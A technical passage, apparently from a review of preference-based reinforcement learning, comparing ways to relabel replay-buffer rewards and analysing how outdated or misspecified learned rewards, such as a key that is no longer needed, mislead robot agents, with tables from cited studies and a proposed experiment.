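| Cheetah, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0.0% |

Only five of the 17 datasets passed. The fifth was a robot kitchen task at 25 percent. The cheetah's random data barely passed and would have failed the 2021 version's 25 percent threshold.

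The check's result depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. These figures come from advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the stored actions and gives more weight to those that did better than expected. With constant zero rewards, all the weights are equal and AWR becomes plain imitation. With true rewards, it scored only 468 on the cheetah's expert data, compared with 4,096 on the medium data. Zero degradation on the expert data may therefore mean that AWR could not use the reward, rather than that the data made the reward unnecessary. AWR also shows no degradation on the hopper's medium-replay data, but Li and colleagues found that wrong rewards hurt other algorithms on the same data.

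Li and colleagues suggest a similar measure for the bias of a dataset, which includes negated rewards:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^\star}{\max\big(J^\star - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\; 0\big)}$$

$J^\star$ approximates the best possible return, and the other terms are the true returns after training with each wrong reward. If the best return is 100 and the lowest of the three true returns is 80, the estimate is 5. If the lowest is 20, the estimate is 1.25, and a reward model can make much more difference.

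A benchmark for rescoring should therefore report how the same algorithm performs on the same data when the rewards are set to zero or negated. Many results on D4RL's locomotion datasets lack these baselines. For example, the data's bias could explain part of Liu and colleagues' success with only 20 comparisons.

### Where the protection ends

Pessimism keeps the policy within the data but doesn't help it choose between behaviours that the data support equally well. The cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so good and bad runs are equally long. Run scores in its medium-expert dataset range from 0 to nearly 100, and Li and colleagues found that policies got worse as the labels moved further from the true reward. The ball in the maze data also moves competently, but towards random goals. Only the reward identifies the right goal, which is why labelling every reward as zero works so badly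 there.

Replay buffers are close to this unfavourable case. The medium-replay datasets contain experience from many versions of a policy as it improved, and an agent can stay within such varied data for a long time in many ways. This goes against the usual advice to collect the most diverse data possible. Diversity raises the best return an agent could reach with the true reward, but also makes the result more sensitive to errors in the reward.

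Online learning removes almost all of this protection. SAC does not keep the agent close to the stored data, and whatever the agent tries enters the buffer. If it finds a pose that the reward model overrates, it can collect thousands of examples of that pose. Li and colleagues note that an online agent therefore needs a reward that ranks policies correctly everywhere, while an offline agent needs this only within the data.

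In online training, giving every unfamiliar step the minimum reward has the same drawback as a large uncertainty penalty, because the agent avoids the behaviour and no judge sees it. The earlier ablation with frozen zeros suggests that such labels should at least be temporary.

Even offline, the bias towards pessimism can make the policy avoid something the user wants if the recordings stop whenever the robot does it. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may then fail to produce the right behaviour.

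### Labels taken directly from the judge's answers

When the judged clips contain enough data, predicting rewards for other steps may be unnecessary. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives every step of a chosen clip a reward of 1 and every step of a rejected clip −1, then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on those clips alone. If no state-action pair appears twice and rewards must lie between −1 and 1, these labels fit the comparisons as well as any labels can, because they maximize the gap between the total rewards of the chosen and rejected clips.

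A reward model can fit the comparisons without getting the rewards right. For example, a clumsy walk that beats a fall is labeled 1 at every step, while a good run that loses to a slightly better one is labeled −1. Comparing the same clip with several others helps because its labels average out, so a clip that wins three of four comparisons ends up at 0.5.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots with scripted comparisons of 20-step clips. Averaging their scores over the robots gives the following:

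| Data | Binary labels | Reward model | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 54.0 | 52.8 | 78.7 |
| Medium-replay | 41.7 | 31.7 | 77.4 |
| Medium-expert | 99.9 | 84.2 | 98.9 |

Binary labels did best on the mixture of medium and expert data, perhaps because the winning clips there come mostly from the expert. On medium data, they scored lower than the reward model for both the hopper and the walker, and their average was higher only because of the cheetah. On replay data, both methods scored far below the true rewards. All the data come from D4RL, and the main comparison has no zero-reward baseline.

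When the buffer is large, the main drawback of training on judged steps alone is the loss of experience. In the walker example, it would discard about 95 percent of the agent's data on the effects of its actions. The unjudged steps could be kept and given the minimum reward, with binary labels on the judged steps, but that brings back the reward bias.

### Similarity to preferred behaviour

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, break up the pairs in a different way. Their method, SARA, puts all chosen clips in one set and all rejected clips in another. A network learns to turn each set into a vector, so that samples from the same set have similar vectors and samples from different sets have dissimilar ones. The reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between the vector of the trajectory so far, $z_t$, and that of all the preferred clips, $z_p^*$:

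$$r_t = \cos(z_t,\, z_p^*)$$

This keeps every reward between −1 and 1. SARA still has to extrapolate, because the network scores every step in the dataset, including steps that were never judged. The reward also depends on earlier steps, so SARA can rescore a buffer only if the buffer keeps each trajectory's steps in order.

SARA is meant for unreliable judges. A wrong answer reverses what a Bradley-Terry model learns from that pair, but in SARA it adds only one misplaced clip to a large set. The researchers took 100 to 500 comparisons per dataset, reversed some answers at random, and compared SARA with the Preference Transformer, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The last two columns give the correlation between learned and true rewards over the whole dataset.

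| Task | Reversed answers | Score, Preference Transformer | Score, SARA | Score, true rewards | Correlation, Preference Transformer | Correlation, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0% | 74.5 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 40% | 58.7 | 65.8 | 92.3 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 0% | 89.6 | 80.5 | 80.8 | −0.09 | 0.55 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 40% | 53.1 | 83.4 | 80.8 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
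| Walker, medium-expert | 0% | 109.7 | 108.4 | 107.6 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 40% | 93.7 | 109.0 | 107.6 | −0.14 | 0.51 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 0% | 53.3 | 50.5 | 54.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 40% | 49.5 | 42.7 | 54.0 | −0.24 | 0.02 |

Across six tasks and four error rates, SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 of 24 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. The paper reports this as statistically significant, but the test assumes the 24 results are independent, and results for the same task share most of their data. SARA had no advantage when the answers were clean and the data was rich in expert behaviour. Rajaram and colleagues recommend it for judges who make mistakes, not as a general replacement, and they haven't adapted it to online training.

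The correlations also support the warning about benchmarks. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the Preference Transformer's rewards were slightly negatively correlated with the true ones, yet the policy trained on them scored higher than one trained on the true rewards. Reward shaping could lower a correlation without changing the best policy, so a correlation near zero doesn't prove that a reward model is useless. Still, a policy's score doesn't measure how accurate the rewards are.

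### Diffusion models as reward functions

In Pang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DPR*, the reward comes from a diffusion model, a network that learns to identify the noise added to its training examples. It does this well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data. DPR trains the network to have a small error on the steps of preferred clips and a large one on those of rejected clips. For a squared error $e$, it computes

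$$D = \exp(-e), \qquad r = -\log(1-D)$$

and averages $r$ over different amounts of noise. An error of 0.1 gives a reward of 2.35, and an error of 5 gives 0.007. A step unlike any preferred clip should therefore get a reward near zero, provided the network does badly on it. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, which can assign any value there, DPR has something close to the minimum label built in.

Like binary labels, DPR treats every step of a winning clip as good and every step of a losing clip as bad. Its conditional version, C-DPR, is meant to handle cases where the losing clip from one pair is better than the winning clip from another. The network predicts the noise twice, once assuming the step is preferred and once assuming it is not, which gives the scores $D^+$ and $D^-$. C-DPR then replaces DPR's score $D$ with $D^+/(D^+ + D^-)$.

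This ratio is a Bradley-Terry model for single steps. It depends only on the difference between the two errors, so it can lose the protection on unfamiliar data. For example, if the errors on a strange posture are 5 and 6, both are large, but the ratio is 0.73 and the reward is 1.31. The network can again assign a high reward to something no judge has seen.

Pang and colleagues report that existing offline algorithms performed better with diffusion-based rewards than with rewards from ordinary networks or transformers. Their tests include the same locomotion datasets, so better scores there are only indirect evidence of better rewards on unsupported steps.

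### Which label fits which data

The choice depends mainly on what the unsupported steps contain and on whether a judge is still available.

| Situation | Label for unsupported steps |
|---|---|
| The agent is still learning online and a judge is available | The current prediction, with new judgments where it looks too high |
| Offline; the judged steps include good behaviour and the rest is mostly poor | The minimum reward, preferably on selected steps |
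| Offline; the judged steps already cover the task well | None: exclude them |
| Offline; some of the best behaviour is unsupported | A penalized prediction, checked with a few new judgments |
| Offline; many comparisons, with enough judged steps to train on | None: use binary labels on the judged steps |
| Offline; the judges often make mistakes | Similarity to the preferred clips |

The fourth situation is the riskiest. Zeros worked there when the good unlabelled data outnumbered the labelled data by 100 to 1, but failed when the two were equal in size. A few comparisons between supported and unsupported clips can show whether the unsupported part contains clips worth keeping. If it does, the minimum label is wrong for those clips.

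An old replay buffer usually contains both early flailing and competent behaviour that serves a different goal. The flailing can safely get the minimum reward if the judged clips already show good walking. The competent behaviour is harder to deal with, because pessimism won't remove it and the policy could easily repeat it. Those steps need to be given a reliable reward or excluded.

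## When outdated means keep their reward

Some competent behaviour in an old buffer consists of obsolete means, which are steps that once helped reach the right goal but no longer do. Suppose a robot used to fetch a key because a locked door was the only way to its goal. The wall now has a gap the robot can walk through, but the reward model may still reward picking up the key. Rescoring doesn't remove that reward, because the current reward model learned it from judgments that made sense at the time.

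### How progress becomes reward

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that judges add up the reward inside each clip and ignore what comes afterwards. Suppose a robot picks up the key in one clip and wanders about in another, and both clips end before the door opens. Both have a true total of 0, so a reward model with the true rewards would predict an even split. If judges choose the key clip 62 percent of the time, the loss is lowest when that clip's total is 0.5 higher, and the reward model will probably assign most of that difference to picking up the key.

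Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what a reward model learns from such judges. They assume that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. In one of their examples, two clips both have a total reward of −2, but one has a regret of 4 and the other of 0. The usual model predicts a tie, while most people would pick the clip without mistakes. In this account, the quantity that judges add up is the optimal advantage:

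$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return if the agent takes action $a$ first and then follows the best policy. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage.

The standard training loss then fits the advantage, and the agent uses it as a reward. Knox and colleagues prove that this does no harm if the advantage is exact. The highest reward in every state is 0, and the actions that earn it are the best ones under the true reward, so an agent that maximizes its reward chooses them. This also speeds up training, because the immediate reward already shows which action is right. In 100 small gridworlds, an agent learned faster from an advantage fitted to 100,000 synthetic comparisons than from the true reward. Hu and colleagues' moving point similarly benefited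 from a learned reward that discouraged detours more strictly than the true one.

Errors in a learned advantage matter most when the agent can go round in a loop. If the learned advantages around some loop add up to more than zero, an agent that uses them as rewards without discounting will circle forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even where the best policy would carry on. Knox and colleagues tested this prediction in 1,080 runs by comparing this agent with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them.

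The proof covers only the environment in which people made their judgments. Suppose fetching the key takes one step, opening the door takes another, and the goal is worth 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the starting position is worth 0.9. Fetching the key and opening the door both have an advantage of 0. Walking into the wall wastes a step, so its advantage is $0.81 - 0.9 = -0.09$. After the gap appears, the same movement leads to the goal, but its learned reward is still −0.09, while the old route scores 0. The agent therefore keeps fetching the key, although all these rewards were correct when the model learned them.

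A reward model that also receives the next state has a better chance of favoring the new route, because the advantage of a step, $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, depends on the next state. With the old values, the new step from the start to the goal scores $1 + 0 - 0.9 = 0.1$, which beats the old route. But no judge has seen that step, so the network would have to extrapolate correctly. The reward model in PEBBLE receives only the state and the action.

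### A small reward for the means

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study reward models that score states alone. They assume that a judge adds up the rewards in a clip and then adds the value of its last state. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and the comparisons link all the states together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

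In their main example, a small amount of this mixture is enough to ruin a policy. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0 and leaves with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. It then reaches the means, which has a reward of −1, and can either stay there or move on to the goal. The goal has a reward of $M$ and returns the agent to the common state.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy earns about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for the means is 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward, and the other learned rewards are correct, then staying at the means earns 1 per step under the learned reward. Moving on earns only 0.21, because the agent spends so long in the common state. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

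The damage is this severe because the agent can rarely return to the goal but can stay at the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues give theorems rather than new experiments, but they cite an example from the Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to cross a ladder to get a key. One agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung, collecting predicted reward for being close to the key.

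That agent would have done well if it had kept going, because the ladder still led to the key. An outdated means can cause trouble even when the agent collects the reward for it only once and then moves on.

### When the old route wins

In the key example, suppose the reward model still gives 0.5 for the key and correctly gives 1 for the goal. The direct path reaches the goal in one step and scores 1. The old route collects 0.5 for the key and reaches the goal one step later:

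$$0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$$

The agent takes the old route and gets a true return of 0.9 instead of 1. It would take the direct path only if the leftover reward $x$ satisfied $x + 0.9 < 1$, or $x < 0.1$. Cutting $x$ from 0.5 to 0.2 would make the reward model more accurate but would not change the agent's route.

If the old route takes $n$ steps longer and the robot gets the key on its first step, the threshold is $1 - 0.9^n$. This is also the true return the agent loses by taking the old route. A leftover reward of 0.5 exceeds this threshold for detours of up to six extra steps (0.47), but not seven (0.52). With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit rises to 68 extra steps.

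A leftover reward that the agent can collect only once can therefore lower the agent's true return by at most the size of that reward. If the agent can collect it repeatedly, that limit no longer applies. Putting the key down and picking it up at every step would be worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ under the learned reward, but the true return would be zero.

An uncertainty penalty does little here, because many judges saw the key and agreed about it. If five reward models predict an average of 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a penalty with $\lambda = 1$ lowers the key's reward to 0.48, and the old route then scores 1.38. Lowering the key's reward below 0.1 would require a $\lambda$ above 20, which would cancel most of the other rewards in the buffer.

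As with the unfamiliar gait, the penalty can even lower the score of the better option. If the models' estimates for the direct step have a standard deviation of 0.5, its score drops from 1 to 0.5. The old route then scores higher, at 0.9, even without a leftover reward for the key.

### Three causes of the same detour

An agent may still fetch the key for one of three reasons. The reward model may have no basis for its estimate because no judged clip shows anything like the key. It may have learned the key's reward from judgments that are now outdated. Or the stored rewards may already be correct, but the critic still has its old estimates. Each problem has a different remedy, so it helps to identify the problem before collecting new judgments.

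The critic is the easiest to check, because this only requires adding up the discounted rewards in one stored trajectory for each route. If the totals are 1.4 for the old route and 1 for the direct path, the rewards are wrong. If they are 0.9 and 1, the rewards are right and the critic is out of date. In that case, training a new critic and policy on the same rescored buffer should produce an agent that takes the direct path.

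*PEBBLE* (2021) notes that SAC is not robust to a changing reward function, and rescoring corrects only the stored rewards, not the critic's estimates. Suppose the critic values fetching the key at 1.4, the correct value is now 0.9, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way to its target each time the step appears in a batch. The estimate falls below 1 after 16 appearances. With a buffer of 190,000 steps and batches of 1,024, a given step appears about once every 186 batches, so this would take about 3,000 batches if the key step were stored only once. A network updates many similar states at once, which can make this faster or slower. The remedy is to train the critic for longer before the agent acts again, or to start a new critic.

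If the rewards are at fault, the next things to check are how far the key step is from the nearest judged step and how much the ensemble disagrees. If the distance is large, the reward is a guess. A few comparisons between clips with and without the key will then help, and a penalty or a minimum label can serve until those comparisons are available.

A small distance and close agreement point to outdated judgments, but the reward could also be correct, since someone might want the robot to carry the key for another reason. To find out, one has to ask the judge again, using new clips of the robot taking each route, recorded after the gap appeared. The old clips aren't enough, because the wall in them is still closed and fetching the key still looks sensible.

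| At the key step | Unsupported state | Outdated judgments | Critic behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest judged step | Far away | Close | Either |
| Ensemble disagreement | Usually high | Low | Either |
| Stored rewards favour | The old route, by chance | The old route | The direct path |
| A new critic on the same rewards chooses | The old route | The old route | The direct path |
| Judge's answer on new clips | Direct path | Direct path | Direct path |
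| Remedy | A few judgments, or a penalty | Remove old judgments, refit and rescore | More critic training, or a new critic |

The problems can also occur together. Once new judgments have corrected the key's reward, the critic still has to catch up.

### Why adding new judgments may not be enough

One remedy is to add new judgments to the preference buffer, but the reward model still has to fit the old ones too. Suppose the buffer contains 100 comparisons between clips that differ only in whether the robot fetches the key, and judges chose the clip with the key in 62 of them. If judges are now indifferent, it takes about 380 new comparisons to bring the key's fitted reward below 0.1. If they now reject the key clip as often as they used to choose it, about 66 are enough. Deleting the 100 old comparisons would lower the fitted reward more than adding either set of new ones.

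*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), a paper on training language models when preferences drift, includes a baseline that does this with a sliding window, which keeps only comparisons close to the current time. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) takes a similar approach to a new task. It pre-trains a reward model on other tasks, then resets the model to its pre-trained weights each time new feedback arrives and refits it on the new task's comparisons.

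Both approaches also discard old judgments that are still valid, such as that falling over is bad, which remains true after someone makes a hole in a wall. *FLoRA* (2025) tries to avoid this loss by adapting an existing reward model to new preferences with a small, low-rank change. On a drawer-closing task, it learned the new preference without forgetting the original reward, unlike the other adapted models in the comparison. When a means becomes obsolete, however, part of the original reward has to be removed. A method that is good at preserving old rewards may also preserve the reward for the key, unless the new comparisons are specifically about the key.

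*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) notes that even one person's preferences change with experience, and that existing methods typically have to retrain a reward model when they do. It proposes a model that infers the reward from a handful of example comparisons given as input. Replacing the examples would replace the outdated judgments without retraining, although the buffer would still need rescoring and the critic would need time to adjust.

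It may also be possible to teach judges not to reward the means in the first place. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people taught to judge clips by a particular rule gave answers that matched it closely. Judges taught to count only what happens inside the clip would call the key clip and the wandering clip a tie. But when trained subjects applied what they had learned in a new domain, their answers no longer conformed to one of the rules taught, possibly because the task was too tiring. Judging this way would also slow training, since rewards for progress are part of what makes learned rewards easy to learn from.

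### Rewards that depend on the wrong part of the scene

A reward model may also stop working after a change because it never recognised the goal. Michaud, Gleave and Russell examined this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), using reward models trained on the true reward at each step, which is much more informative than comparisons.

In their simplest environment, an agent moves through a small grid to a goal block in the top left or bottom right corner. It gets a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model sees images of the grid before and after each step. Calculating the true reward requires finding the goal in the first image and checking whether the agent covers it in the second. But when the researchers measured how strongly the predicted reward responded to each pixel, they found that the first image hardly mattered.

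The researchers suspected that the model was checking only whether a goal block was visible in the second image. An agent standing on the block hides it, so a missing block would normally mean success. They tested this with edited images. With the goal removed, the model predicted a reward close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. With two goals and the agent on one of them, it predicted a reward close to 0. With many goals, the prediction was negative.

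They then trained new policies in a version of the environment with goals in both corners. The reward model's predictions were now quite wrong, at around 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet the policies did almost as well as those trained on the true reward, because being on a goal still scored higher than being anywhere else. Michaud and colleagues suggest that adding an object that deletes the goal blocks when touched would be disastrous, because the agent would go straight to it.

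The Atari results are similarly mixed. In Seaquest, the predicted reward depended mainly on the score display, which changes at the moment the player earns a point. In Breakout, where the display changes one step late, it depended on the ball. The researchers removed the display and trained policies for 10 million steps:

| Game | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, with score | 360.3 | 141.9 |
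| Breakout, without score | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, with score | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest, without score | 934.0 | 540.0 |

Without the display, the Seaquest reward model's predictions became much noisier, and the policy's return fell by 24 percent. But a policy trained on the true reward had a 47 percent drop in return, so the 24 percent drop can't be attributed to the reward model. Breakout returns also fell, even though the reward model's predictions there stayed the same.

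A wrong prediction after a change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the policy will perform worse. In the key example, one can edit stored states to put the key in the robot's hand, or to open or close the gap in the wall, and see how the reward changes. If the reward rises by 0.5 whenever the robot holds the key, whether the gap is open or closed, the model is rewarding the means itself. Adding up the learned rewards along both routes then shows whether 0.5 is enough to change the agent's choice.

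### Repairing a reward with comparisons between policies

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a human-written reward function that leads to bad behaviour. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps this function and learns a correction $g$ to add to it. PBRR could start from an outdated reward model instead, though the paper doesn't try this.

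In each round, PBRR trains a policy on the current reward and compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which only has to be different enough to be informative. The correction minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + c_1\,\underset{\text{ranked correctly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + c_2\,\underset{\text{ranked wrongly}}{\text{mean}}\big[g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2\big]$$

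The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second discourages changes to the reward where the original reward agrees with the judge. The third applies where they disagree and discourages changes to the preferred trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the rejected trajectory's reward.

In the example with the key, the current policy takes the old route, which scores 1.4, and a reference policy takes the direct path, which scores 1. The judge prefers the direct path, so the loss lowers the old route's score by more than 0.4 and leaves the direct path's score roughly unchanged. Near-policy questions might never produce this comparison, because both clips would show a robot fetching the key.

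The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks: setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, controlling autonomous vehicles where a road joins a motorway, and watering tomatoes in a gridworld. A script made the comparisons using the true reward, and each method ran with three random seeds. Each round used 361 comparisons for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic. These are many more than the 100 comparisons in the walker experiments, though the 361 come from only 19 trajectories per policy.

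After two rounds, PBRR had a higher true return than every alternative on three tasks. On the fourth, the traffic task, it matched a method that learned the reward from scratch. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every alternative on all four tasks and was more stable on all but the insulin task. The paper shows these results as curves, so the sizes of the gaps are hard to state. PBRR still matched or beat the others when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

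In the tomato task, a means becomes outdated within a single episode, because the agent earns a reward for its first visit to a tomato and nothing for returning. After 1,800 comparisons, many of which favored visiting more tomatoes, the method that learned from scratch had learned to reward every entry into a tomato's square, and its policy stayed at one tomato. The judge compared entire episodes, so it had no future progress to consider. The reward model made the mistake because visits and success went together in the data.

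PBRR avoided this mistake, and new policies trained on its repaired rewards were close to optimal on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks. Training for longer than during the repair improved performance on the pandemic task but eventually worsened it on the insulin task.

The choice of reference policy limits what PBRR can repair. In the paper's small example, the repaired reward ranks the current policy above the reference and the judge agrees, so correction stops even though a better option exists. If the reference policy also fetches the key, no comparison will count against fetching it. The paper's experiments also used PPO, which doesn't keep old experience, so they don't show how well a repaired reward would work for rescoring.

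### Experiments that change the reward midway

The closest experiments on stored experience use true rewards. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, study agents that learn a model of their environment from a replay buffer. At first, one end point gives a reward of 4 and another gives 2. Later the first reward drops to 1, and the agent isn't told. After the change, it trains only in an inescapable zone around the first end point, but the researchers test it from everywhere. A good agent should head for the second end point wherever that point is still reachable.

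Old rewards in the buffer interfere with learning the new ones. A model that averages the rewards it has seen will predict a higher reward for the first end point than for the second until the new visits outnumber the old ones by two to one. A smaller buffer loses the old rewards sooner, but it also loses the agent's experience of the rest of the environment. The proposed solution is to delete old steps only near new ones. A network learns which states are a few actions apart, and when a neighbourhood is full, each new step replaces the oldest one there. This substantially improved adaptation in several agents, including versions of PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known model-based methods.

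Rescoring with a correct reward model would solve the same problem without deleting anything, since every old visit would get a reward of 1. But rescoring doesn't change where a stored step leads. In the key example, the buffer still contains steps in which the robot walks into the wall and stays where it is. If nine out of ten stored attempts are of this kind and the state doesn't show whether the gap is open, the critic values the direct path at

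$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.83$$

The agent still fetches the key, even with perfect rewards and a new critic, because the old route is worth 0.9. The direct path has the higher value only when successful attempts make up about 47 percent of those in the buffer. Local deletion would help here. It might also suit the preference buffer, where each new comparison could replace the oldest one about similar states without removing the judgments about falling over.

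Other studies change what the user wants. *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024) changes a person's preference during a run of 20 episodes and examines how far performance drops and how quickly it recovers, but the agent infers the preference from the person's behaviour rather than from comparisons. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, lists goal switches, reward relabeling and preference reversals among the usual tests for agents that adapt without retraining. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* does compare rescored with unrescored labels, in its ablation with frozen zeros, but the task stays the same.

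None of these studies changes the task midway, relearns the reward from comparisons and rescores the buffer, and a published experiment that does all three is hard to find. The key task would be a suitable place to run one. In the first phase, the door is the only way to the goal, and an agent trains with PEBBLE. Then the gap opens, and the researchers add the same few direct crossings to every buffer, so that no agent fails merely because it never tried the gap. The runs would differ as follows:

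| Run | Judgments used | Buffer | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Old only | Rescored | Old |
| B | Old and new | Rescored | Old |
| C | New only | Rescored | Old |
| D | New only | Old rewards kept | Old |
| E | None, true reward | Rescored | Old |
| F | None, true reward | Rescored | New |
| G | None, true reward | Rescored, wall collisions removed | New |

If C switches to the direct path much sooner than B, the old judgments are delaying B's switch. The gap between C and D measures the effect of rescoring, the gap between E and F measures the delay in the critic, and the gap between F and G measures the effect of outdated transitions. Repeating A without clips of the key in the first phase would show what happens when the key's reward is only a guess.

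The usual scripted judge adds up true rewards, and the only true reward in this task is at the goal. It would score the key clip and the wandering clip equally, so the key would never get a reward and the experiment would show no problem. The script should also add the value of each clip's last state, as in Marklund and colleagues' model, and calculate that value for the current layout. Experimenters could then vary the leftover reward through the weight of this term and the threshold through the length of the old route. If the arithmetic above is right, agents with an up-to-date critic and buffer should switch to the direct path when the leftover reward falls below $1 - \gamma^n$.
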